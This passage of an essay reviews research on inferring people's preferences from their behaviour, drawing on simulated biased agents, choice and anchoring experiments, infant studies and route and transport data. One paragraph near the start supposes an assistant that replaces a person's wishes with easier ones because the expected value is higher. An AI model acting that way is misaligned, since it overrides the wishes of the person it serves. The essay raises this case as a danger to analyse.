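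Aronowitz hopes the choice is possible and does not prove otherwise, but thinks making it will require new, partly normative standards for what it means for a limited creature to reason well. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, although in Aronowitz's case both competing descriptions are reasonable.

### What the assumption of full rationality settles

An observer who assumes that the agent is fully rational avoids these disputes. This assumption fixes the planner, so she only has to find the reward. It also rules out the reversed description and the person who wants nothing. If H's reward depends only on which buttons it presses and when, she is left with the third row of the table. She still faces the ambiguities that remain when the choice rule is known, including the reward for doing whatever one does, but she has ways of reducing them.

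An observer who assumes the agent is rational has to treat every mistake as a preference. If a student wants $7.12 for her mug, the observer has to conclude that she came to value it more when she received it. If a woman binges on sugar, the observer has to conclude that she wanted the cake more than the health she says she cares about. Softmax choice allows for random mistakes, but not for a mistake that someone makes every day.

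The third row also implies that surgery on H changes H's preferences and never overrides them. This could be dangerous if the observer is a machine that can press X. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can replace a person's wishes with others that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the best it can do by her present wishes is worth 1, satisfying the new ones would be worth 200, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that the new wishes would really be hers. Replacing her wishes has an expected value of at least 0.01 × 200 = 2, even if it achieves nothing by her present wishes. Since this is more than 1, the assistant will replace them.

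## Tests on simulated agents with known rewards

To test these methods, researchers have to compare the inferred reward with the true one, but nobody knows a real person's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people does not solve this, because experimenters would have to assume something about how people's biases affect their answers, and the test would not reveal a wrong assumption. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a person has.

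With a simulated agent, a researcher can write down a reward function and a program that pursues it in some flawed way. An observer who sees only the agent's actions infers the reward, and the researcher checks the answer against the original function. Behaviour alone cannot separate the agent's reward from its planning method, so the observer in each test has to assume something about how the agent plans.

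### Past the donut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman simulated agents with false beliefs or inconsistent discounting. The agents walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. An agent with hyperbolic discounting values a payoff d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means a more impatient agent.

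One agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A rational agent that preferred donuts would have gone to the other donut shop, which was closer to where she started, and one that preferred the café would have kept walking. But suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 5 to Alice and the café is worth 8. If the donut shop is 3 steps from where she starts and the café is 5, the donut's discounted value is 5/4 = 1.25 and the café's is 8/6 = 1.33, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 5 and the café, now 2 steps away, is worth only 8/3 = 2.67, so she goes in. An observer who knew everything except the café's value could conclude that it lies between 7.5 and 15, because Alice would not have headed for the café if it were lower and would have walked past the donut shop if it were higher.

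Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

Evans and colleagues' observer assumes softmax choice but allows for both kinds of discounting and for false beliefs, and infers these together with the utilities. In one test, an agent went to the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. An observer that assumed consistent discounting would conclude that the agent prefers donuts and that the café trip was noise. Their observer gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café.

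They checked this answer against human judgement instead of a known reward. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. In a group of that size, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so it does not show that people agreed with the model. People's written explanations of a single trip are better evidence. They most often suggested false beliefs or simple preferences, for example that Alice did not know about the nearer donut shop, or that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. People suggested temptation less often. The model's three most probable explanations were the same as theirs, and it also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the trip only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, like the 7.5 to 15 above.

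People can misjudge one another, so an inference that matches their judgements may still be wrong. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An observer who doesn't know what kind of flaw an agent has might try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. They used six kinds of agent: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one agent that was overconfident and one that was underconfident about where its moves would take it. They also made a noisy version of each.

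Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model the unknown planner. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on all similar maps, but this still allows the reversed description, in which the agent hates the reward and plans as badly as possible. They therefore needed a second assumption and tried two. In one version, the observer knew the true rewards on 7,000 maps, trained the network on those and then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, the observer assumed that the agent was close to rational, so she first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

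The first column of numbers shows how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over all twelve agents. The second shows how often the observer correctly predicted the perfect planner's moves after the walls changed.

| What the observer did | Reward recovered | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
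| Assumed softmax choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned both, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learned both, with no starting point | 3% | 72% |

The last method predicted the agent's behaviour best but recovered almost none of its reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

In a further comparison, an exact planning formula recovered 98% of the reward from the perfect planner, while the learned networks recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. I think their results are more encouraging than this suggests. The exact formula did well on most of the biased agents without noise, but recovered only 9% from the noisy version of the perfect planner. It averaged 72% over all twelve agents, less than either of the learned planners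 that had a second assumption.

Later work has largely removed the loss. *Supervised Reward Inference* reran the benchmark with a network that infers an agent's reward from its policy without learning a planner. On all twelve agents, the network matched or beat the version of Shah and colleagues' method that uses known rewards. It also came close to the maximum.

The same approach worked for a simulated robot arm whose demonstrations were very poor. In one test, the arm was supposed to show where an object should go, but it only reached towards the spot and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 0 means that the object stays as far from the goal as it began and 1 means that it is at the goal throughout. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored zero or less. In another test, the arm circled the mirror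 image of the goal, and the inferred reward was still nearly as good as the true one, because an observer can easily correct for a consistent mistake after seeing enough examples of it.

The researcher needs many labelled examples. The main tests used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for moving an object fell to 0.02, although the true-reward score was 0.90. A researcher can label states easily in a simulator because she wrote the rewards, but she cannot do this for a real person.

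### Mistakes that reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational agent is often not the easiest to learn from, although they had expected it to be. They created eight kinds of irrationality, each by changing one part of the equation that a rational agent uses to plan. For instance, an optimistic agent overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one looks only a few steps ahead.

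The tests placed these agents in small random decision processes with 64 possible rewards. An observer who knew exactly how each agent was irrational used Bayes' rule to infer its reward. The observer's error was the log loss, −log P(true reward), which is zero if the observer is certain of the right answer. After 30 recorded steps, the error was lower than with a rational agent for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at one or more strengths. The exception was an agent that perceives gains and losses unevenly.

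This happens because a rational agent may act the same way under different rewards. On one icy grid, a large prize lies beyond a hole and a smaller one is nearby. The rational agent always goes round the hole to the large prize, so the observer can't tell whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the small prize if it is worth anything, so the observer can tell from its behaviour.

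A simulated driver merging into traffic gave similar results. There were four possible rewards, so an observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, and the log loss was 1.383. When it planned three steps ahead, it would drive off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed. The log loss fell to 0.690, about the same as if the observer had narrowed the four rewards down to two.

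Random mistakes can help for the same reason. The observer could work out how much the agent preferred R to L only because it sometimes went to L. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases softmax choices fully reveal the reward while perfect choices reveal nothing about it. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

However, the comparison was between the rational agent and the most informative strength of each bias, which was picked after the results were known. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones. So some irrational agents are easier to learn from than rational ones, but we can't tell from this whether people are among them.

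### Options the agent did not consider

The observer may also be wrong about which options an agent was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

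One experiment simulated a person and a robot on four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. The person picked the best route from her own list, and the robot inferred her reward by assuming she had made a softmax choice from a different list. The robot's regret was how much less true reward it earned than a robot that knew her list.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Whose list has the best route | Average regret |
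|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Both | 0.04 |
| Longer | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | 0.00 |
| Longer | Only the robot's | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Only the robot's | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical error did no harm. The first two rows are exact opposites because the person picks the best route from either list. Swapping her list with the robot's therefore turns each loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages zero whenever the person would make the same choice from both lists and each list is equally likely to be hers or the robot's. But that average includes both lucky and unlucky errors, and an unlucky one still leaves the person worse off.

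In the last row, regret reached 24.7. This can happen when the person's route is the worst on the robot's list. In one case, she had two poor options and took the one with slightly less lava. The other routes on the robot's list were all shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that she preferred lava and longer routes.

Freedman and colleagues drew most of the lists at random, but also tested a more natural mistake. A person who hears the word "goal" might consider only routes that end there, even if a route that ends elsewhere would avoid the lava. She then walks through lava to reach the goal, and the robot wrongly infers that she rejected the route that avoided it. The robot's regret in this case was 0.67.

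They suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt. This would reduce the worst errors in their table, but it would not help the peanut shopper, because the robot's mistake was to include a packet she had not seen. The robot needs to know what she noticed. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer what an agent notices from its behaviour. They estimated which objects simulated drivers attended to in real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company.

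### What a wrong choice rule costs

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who assumes softmax choice when the agent actually has one of the other biases they studied. The observer often did worse than if she had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept her prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small nearby prize because it can't see a large one further away, and the observer concludes that the far prize can't be much larger. Her inferences were scored by log loss, which penalises a mistake more heavily the more confident she is in it.

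A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. The observer usually did better than with softmax even if she misjudged the strength of the bias, as long as she knew its kind. She also did better than with softmax even if she mistook an agent that planned only a few steps ahead for one that discounted the future too steeply, or the reverse.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked more generally whether a small error in the assumed choice rule leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They prove that it can lead to a large one when actions are continuous. For any record of behaviour, there is an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

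Suppose the record shows a driver turning the wheel by 12.3 degrees. Such an agent would behave as assumed, except that under its true reward it chooses angles extremely close to 12.3 unusually often. The range of angles is so narrow that the agent's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the record now fits the true reward best. Like Skalse and Abate's worst cases, this example is somewhat contrived.

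Hong and colleagues then give a condition that rules it out. As any reward parameter increases, an action may become more likely and then less likely, but never less likely and then more likely again. (Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves.) If this is true of both the agent and the observer's model, then

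average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the observer's predicted choice probabilities are from the agent's, averaged over the states the agent visits. Because the left-hand side is squared, halving the bound on the observer's error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value.

Sensible agents can break the condition. On one 3 × 3 grid, moving up is the best action if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. So Hong and colleagues also ran tests. On small grids with lava, a safe stopping point worth 1 and a goal worth 3, their agents either underestimated a 30% risk of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In the video game Lunar Lander, the agent either misjudged the power of its engines or had not finished learning to play. The observer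 had to infer where the agent was trying to land, and assumed near-optimal play with correct beliefs. In all of these tests, small divergences led to small errors in the reward.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation network, the observer's estimate of the landing site steadily improved.

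These results are reassuring, but the tests were easy in one respect, since the observer had to infer only one number. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data would identify that number uniquely, which excludes the huge shaping terms behind some of Skalse and Abate's examples. Hong and colleagues' formulas for particular biases are also loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the formula allows a divergence of up to 4.4. That is more than the divergence that would result if the agent always did something the observer thought only 2% likely. The tests are therefore better evidence than the formulas that small errors of this kind do little harm.

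More recent work provides some of the theory. Villin and colleagues show that when the observer is wrong only about the noise scale, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches add very little loss. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers agents that are still improving, like the half-trained lander. It proves that if a softmax learner's own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, but it does not test this in simulation.

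*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't use choice rules. The observer states how far each of several agents might fall short of the best possible behaviour, then keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. She has to know how much the agents' mistakes reduce their performance, but not what the mistakes are.

### Whether real agents have these biases

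Simulated agents have only the biases that researchers knew how to program. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people have a mixture of biases, some of which nobody has discovered yet. An observer who does well with simulated agents that each have one of eight kinds of irrationality might do badly with a person who has three of them at once and a fourth that was not simulated.

The simulated biases are also unusually stable. Each of Shah and colleagues' agents planned in the same way on every map. The researchers call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. A man might be short-sighted about food but careful about his pension, and an observer who assumed he planned both in the same way would then draw the wrong conclusions about his preferences from how he saves.

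Adding real data solves only part of the problem. Banerjee and colleagues used real traffic scenes but simulated the drivers. The network that imitated ten Lunar Lander players learned from real people but combined them into one player. If half of them steer too far left and half too far right, the imitation may look like a single player who steers at random, a bias none of them has.

A researcher who builds a simulated agent also knows whether it is biased, which may be impossible to learn by watching a real agent. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for one class of fixed biases, a biased user in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased user in another, however long the observer watches. For confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, the observer can tell the two users apart by intervening with a series of rounds that carry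 no reward.

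## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike the simulated agents, real people might choose too inconsistently to fit any utility function. Economists can check this in the laboratory, where they set the budgets and finish before people's tastes have much time to change.

### Snacks and coin tosses

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave 11 lists of snacks to 31 children aged about 7, 42 aged about 11 and 55 economics undergraduates. Each list offered between three and seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, with more of one meaning less of the other. The participants circled the combination they liked best on each list, knowing they would get to keep one of their 11 choices. The researchers counted how many of each person's choices conflicted with another under GARP, the rule against circles of revealed preference, and computed Afriat's efficiency index,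 which is 1 for a perfectly consistent buyer.

| Group | Average conflicting choices, out of 11 | Average efficiency index | People with no conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the youngest children were much more consistent than the random choosers, who picked each combination as often as the participants did on average. The 11-year-olds were as consistent as the students. The 7-year-olds had twice as many conflicts as the students but almost the same efficiency, so most of their conflicts must have been small. Among the 11-year-olds, those who scored higher on a mathematics test did not have significantly fewer conflicts.

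These percentages depend on the test as well as the people. Harbaugh and colleagues mention an experiment in which 24 of 42 students violated GARP when choosing among eight goods, and another in which only 9% of 142 students did when dividing money between themselves and someone else. They warn against concluding that only 26% of 7-year-olds can choose rationally, since some of those who passed might fail a harder test.

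The first participants in the experiment were graduate students and professors of economics, who knew the theory. In interviews afterwards, they said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations of the theory than about getting the snacks they liked. Most took only crisps or only juice, because they knew that this would be consistent with the theory. An observer could have fitted a utility function to their choices and learned almost nothing about their taste in snacks.

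In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a larger test with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each round. In one round, for example, a person could put up to 50 points in blue or up to 100 in red. At the end the researchers paid out one round, at €0.25 a point.

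Choi and colleagues report that participants had an average efficiency index of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. Only 23% of the participants had no violations, but all of the simulated people had some. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated people. So a utility function fits most people's choices fairly well, though seldom perfectly. Younger, richer and better educated people were more consistent on average. Among households with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though a correlation can't establish what it is.

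Someone can pass the test and still choose badly. If a fair coin decides which account pays out, a participant who always puts everything in the blue account is perfectly consistent, even if he could have had 100 points in red instead of 50 in blue. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added to each participant's record a copy with the colours swapped. This participant's record then also includes a choice of 50 red points over 100 blue ones, which contradicts his original choice. On these doubled records the average index fell to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that people value a point equally in either colour.

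Choi and colleagues add that people sometimes choose consistently because they use a simple rule to cope with a complicated task. For example, if a man always puts the same number of points in both accounts, his choices fit the utility function of someone who cannot bear any risk. He may really be that cautious, or he may have wanted to finish the survey quickly.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

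People can also be consistent about values they have just made up. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

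| Last two digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $11.73 | $8.64 | $16.09 |
| Highest fifth of students | $27.91 | $37.55 | $26.18 | $55.64 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers, although the number had nothing to do with wine or keyboards. But the relative prices were sensible. Over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. In both rows, students offered about 35% more for the rare wine than for the average wine.

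Ariely and colleagues explain this by assuming that people start with only a rough range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman's number ends in 25, and she finds any price from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine and any price from $10 to $50 reasonable for the rare one. When asked whether she would buy the average wine at $25, she could answer either way, and happens to say yes. To be consistent with that answer, she then has to price the rare wine above $25, since it is better.

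GARP only compares a person's choices with one another. If the woman remembers her first answer and keeps later ones consistent with it, she will never violate GARP, and an observer can construct a utility function that fits all her purchases. But if her number had ended in 08, she might have been just as consistent around a much lower price, and the observer would have constructed a different function. Passing the test therefore does not show that she had a stable preference before the first question. Observing more purchases would not help, because she would keep those consistent with her first answer too.

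Ariely and colleagues also used an experience that people could sample first, to rule out the explanation that the students had been unsure what the products were like. They played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds, then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, the first group asked for an average of 40 cents per sound and the second for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the sound lasted longer, in similar proportions, and the gap between them did not close as they gained experience.

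The gap also persisted in another experiment, in which groups of six to eight people bid against each other in a market to be paid for listening to the sounds. Bids converged within each group, but the level depended on the amount in the group's first question. People first asked about 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents a sound, while those first asked about a dollar earned 59 cents.

Some of the participants' preferences were more stable than their prices. In one version, people ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk has gone off, and their arbitrary number made no significant difference to the ranking. So they may have known how unpleasant the sound was but not how to turn that into money. That can explain only part of the effect, because it also appeared when no money was involved. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people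 to choose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the sound. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of sound would put up with 82 seconds on average, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

A follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reports three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. An observer inferring such a person's utility for the experience could get even its sign wrong.

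### Whether the anchoring results hold up

Later experiments have cast doubt on the most striking of these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, had 79 students generate a random number on a computer and then state the lowest price they would accept for each of six products. The price was significantly related to the number only for a financial calculator. That effect disappeared when they asked another 78 students how much they would pay, and they found no effect for lotteries.

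Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it as obvious as they could that the price was random. Each of their 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with below-median rolls asked for €5.79 on average and people with above-median rolls for €6.07, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the one in the original study.

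They also compared 19 studies that used real payments. A first number reliably moved people's valuations when it was informative or might have seemed so, but not when people could see that it was random. Digits from a social security number count as possibly seeming informative, because about a third of the participants in one earlier study said they had thought the digits were informative. However, of the 19 studies, only their own experiment and those of Fudenberg and colleagues used obviously random numbers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review, covers 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds. It finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number is random or when people have money at stake.

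Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one well-known attempt to repeat the experiments with unpleasant sounds was wrongly reported as a failure, because its results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

It now seems doubtful that a number people know to be meaningless can triple what they will pay for wine. But an observer can still misread people who respond only to numbers they take for hints. If a student offers $56 for a keyboard because a high number made him think that keyboards are expensive, his offer reveals a belief about prices, and an observer who treats it as a measure of how much he likes keyboards will be wrong. This is the same mistake as assuming that the walker had heard the forecast correctly. Hints also don't explain everything. When Ariely and colleagues gave people three numbers in turn, for three different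 sounds, those who began with 90 cents and ended with 10 still asked for more at the end than those given the same numbers in the opposite order (63 cents compared with 45). If people had treated the numbers as equally good information, the order should not have mattered.

### Infants and efficient action

People constantly attribute stable preferences to one another, whether or not they have them, and start very young. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight to the large circle, which they had never seen it do. Infants who had first watched the circle jump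 with no barrier in its way did not show this difference. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* concludes that the infants had identified the circle's goal and were judging whether it pursued that goal rationally.

The paper takes its name from Dennett, but infants may be doing something simpler than he described. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which extends the finding to 9-month-olds, compares two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. One is "to get to the other side", and the other is that it wanted to be there. The first explains the action by its result and the obstacles in the way, without mentioning the chicken's mind. The report argues that infants begin with such explanations and only later add desires and beliefs. Csibra (2003) points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that once someone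 sees an action as directed at a goal, she can then attribute the desires and beliefs that would fit it.

In these experiments, the circle had only one possible goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals from the Costs of Actions*, showed infants an animated character with two possible targets. The character would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach the first target, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the second. When both targets were then equally easy to reach, infants looked longer if the character went to the first.

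The reasoning is the same as in the umbrella example. The first target must be worth more to the character than the effort of a low jump and less than the effort of a medium one, while the second must be worth more than the effort of a medium jump, so the character should prefer the second. Infants could have reached the same expectation by associating the second target with higher jumps. To make this explanation less likely, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths, and got the same result. The common feature of the three versions was how much effort the character seemed willing to make for each target.

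### Adults and the inverse-planning model

With adults, researchers can compare judgements with a model's predictions in more detail. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed people an animated figure moving around a simple maze with three marked goals. They stopped the animation at various points and asked how likely the figure was to be heading for each goal. Their model assumed softmax choice and used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path, much as in Bayesian IRL.

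When the model allowed the figure to change its goal along the way, its probabilities had a correlation of over 0.9 with people's average ratings. A version with a single fixed goal matched the ratings less well, because people readily accepted that a figure had changed its goal when it turned round. A rule of thumb based only on the last move also did less well. The researchers chose the three possible goals and tuned the noise level to fit the ratings, which made a close match easier to achieve. But the match is still good evidence that people expect others to take efficient routes, with some allowance for error.

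This is a different kind of success from recovering the true reward of a simulated agent. The figure in the maze had no real goal, so the model could correctly predict only what people would say about it. If people expect efficient action before they can talk, it is not surprising that they agree about the figure's goal and find the answer obvious. Their agreement does not make the answer correct, since people who share an assumption will agree even where it is false.

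The same approach works for single choices. In *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) had people rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model that inverts a noisy choice rule predicted the rankings well.

For example, suppose an observer thinks that a caramel is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to a boy, and that every other sweet is worth 1 to him. The observer also thinks that the boy chooses by softmax with a noise scale of 1.

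| What the boy takes | What he leaves | Probability that a caramel is worth 3 to him |
|---|---|---|
| A caramel | A mint | 64% |
| A caramel | A mint, a toffee and a fudge | 81% |
| A caramel, a toffee and a fudge | A mint | 53% |

He takes a caramel every time, but the second choice is the best evidence that he likes caramels, because he gave up the most for one. The third is hardly evidence, since almost anyone would take three sweets over one.

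In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly. This supports softmax over the strict rule as a description of how people infer each other's preferences. But people also recognise mistakes that have a cause. For example, they don't conclude that a man who locks himself out of his house wanted to be outside.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model of goal inference in which agents may plan only a few steps ahead, confuse a goal with a similar one, or do something they did not intend. They asked people to infer goals from flawed attempts to collect gems behind locked doors and to stack blocks. The model matched people's answers better than models that assume agents are nearly optimal.

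Observers can allow only for mistakes they recognise. Suppose a student offers $56 for a keyboard but would have offered $16 if the first question he was asked had been different. A classmate who sees the offer will presumably think that he badly wants a keyboard, and he may well agree. Both are treating the price as a fact about his tastes, though it depends largely on which question came first.

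## Data from roads, markets and courts

Taxi drivers and judges make thousands of decisions that matter more than a choice between crisps and juice. Researchers can't check the preferences they infer from these decisions against the true ones, but they can test whether the inferred preferences predict other choices, including those made after prices, roads or rules change. They can also test whether any plausible preferences would explain what people did, much as GARP does for purchases.

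### Bus engines and routes

The standard example in economics is Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace their engines. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to maintain and may break down with passengers on board. Rust had ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses. He assumed that Zurcher minimised expected long-run costs, apart from influences Rust could not see, and estimated how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of an old one.

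Rust could then calculate how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. As with any known charge, every reward that fits the old behaviour leads to the same prediction, provided Rust knows how much a dollar is worth in that reward. However, he tested the model on Zurcher's past decisions, not on Zurcher's response to a new price.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their model separates the destination from drivers' road preferences, so the same reward can predict trips to places no driver in the data visited. Rawat and Rust report that the model was nearly 80% accurate on trips not used to fit it.

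Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' route preferences across most of the world's roads. They fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, then tested it on trips from other days. They compared it with a system that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They report that, worldwide, the route suggested using the inferred reward matched the whole route the user took on 50% of car trips, compared with 43% for the other system, a relative improvement of 16%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds, the relative improvement was 24%. A closer match to the routes drivers took does not establish that drivers liked the new suggestions better.

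Barnes and colleagues also compared several kinds of reward in nine cities.

| How the route was chosen | Car trips matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time | 40% |
| Time plus hand-tuned penalties | 43% |
| Inferred reward, a weighted sum of road features | 46% |
| Inferred reward, with a separate number for every road segment | 49% |
| The same, combined with a neural network | 50% |

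About half of the improvement over the hand-tuned system came from giving every road segment its own reward. Such rewards can reproduce drivers' habits without explaining them. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. Interpreted as a preference, this reward would mean that drivers like going through the gate. It predicts their routes well, but it would still favour that road if someone closed the gate.

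Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards they learned will not reflect what users prefer. Another reason for this may be that all the trips came from people using the app's navigation. These people presumably often took the route it suggested, so the learned rewards may partly reflect a tendency to follow directions.

The trips also did little to settle which choice rule drivers follow. With the most detailed reward, the rule from Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of car trips in the nine cities and maximum entropy matched 50.1%. A hybrid rule, which assumes that drivers consider every possible route for the next ten road segments but only the best route after that, matched 50.3%. Despite their similar accuracy, these rules can lead to different conclusions about what drivers want.

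### Predictions after a change

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a model can match people's routes without recovering their preferences. Suppose a woman always takes the ring road, although the road through town is five minutes faster. She may dislike traffic lights, or she may think the town road is slower. Both explanations predict every trip she makes, so watching thousands more would not show which is right. But if her phone starts showing the true travel times and she switches to the town road, she was probably mistaken about the times.

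Correctly predicting behaviour after a change is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting existing data, because the change could have exposed a wrong explanation. A toll on the ring road would be a weaker test, since both explanations could predict the same response.

A well-known test came in the 1970s, when the San Francisco area opened a rail system called BART. Before it opened, McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters, inferred how they weighed features of a journey such as time and cost, and predicted how many would take the new train. In his 2000 Nobel lecture, McFadden reported that they had predicted 6.3% of commuters and that the actual figure was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been 15%. He added that they were lucky to get so close, given their margin of error. The result is good evidence that the inferred preferences carried over to the new situation,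 but errors in the weights on time and cost could have cancelled out.

Economists also use inferred preferences to judge which policies would be better for people. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2022 study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues found that Denmark could make most citizens better off, collect more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol.

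If Denmark made this change, economists could check the predictions about revenue and emissions. Checking whether people were better off would be much harder, because the study measures this using the inferred preferences. For example, if buyers underestimate how much they will spend on petrol, an observer who assumes their beliefs are accurate will conclude that they care less about running costs than they do. The observer may then underestimate how much a higher petrol tax would hurt them.

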